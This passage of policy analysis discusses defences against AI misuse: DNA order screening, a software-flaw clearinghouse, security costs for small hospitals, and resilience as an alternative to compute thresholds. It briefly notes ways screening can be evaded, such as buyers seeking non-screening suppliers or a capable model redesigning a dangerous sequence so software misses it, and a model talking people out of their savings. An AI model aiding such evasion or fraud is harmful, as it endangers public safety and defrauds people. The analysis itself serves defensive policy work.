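Some measures, such as DNA screening, don't require anyone to know who trained a model. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A model may help someone design a virus, but that person still needs the physical DNA. Screening works the same way whether the model took 10^23 or 10^27 operations to train, and even if the customer didn't use AI.

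The main weakness of screening DNA orders is that it doesn't cover every source. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, a buyer can keep trying until they find the one that doesn't, although each refusal gives a supplier a chance to alert the authorities. People can also make some DNA on their own machines. The screening software also has to improve along with AI models, because a capable model might redesign a dangerous sequence so that the software no longer recognises it.

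Computer security has a similar point of control, because one repair to a widely used program can protect every user who installs it. The White House order sets up a clearinghouse, run with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which repairs are most urgent. Speed matters because attackers can use a published repair to attack users who have not yet received it, as in the earlier Firefox experiment.

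Defence has its own fixed costs. Suppose a hospital needs to spend $200,000 a year on specialist staff to keep its systems secure, whether it has 50 beds or 1,000. The small hospital pays $4,000 per bed and the large one $200. Cheaper attacks would therefore do the most damage to small organisations that can't afford this work. The order tries to reduce the problem by making security tools easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get.

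The argument for relying more on such defences is that they don't depend on any of the four conditions. If training keeps getting cheaper, a threshold will leave a growing number of dangerous models unsupervised, but a repaired program will still be safe from attacks on the old flaw. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose proposal concentrates on the largest companies, say that the spread of highly dangerous abilities would justify "massive societal investment" in protecting critical infrastructure.

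This argument is strongest where an attacker has to get past something that defenders control, such as a DNA supplier or a piece of software, and weaker where there is no such point of control. For example, a model could persuade people to hand over their savings just by talking to them. Defenders may also not know what to prepare for unless somebody first examines the most capable models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect to be especially useful for defence. Fist and colleagues accordingly list resilience as one of seven areas for action, alongside transparency and verification.

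Governments would need to start building these defences while dangerous models were still expensive, because they take a long time to put in place. DNA suppliers in many countries have to agree on screening, and hospitals are slow to replace their computer systems. Meanwhile, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.
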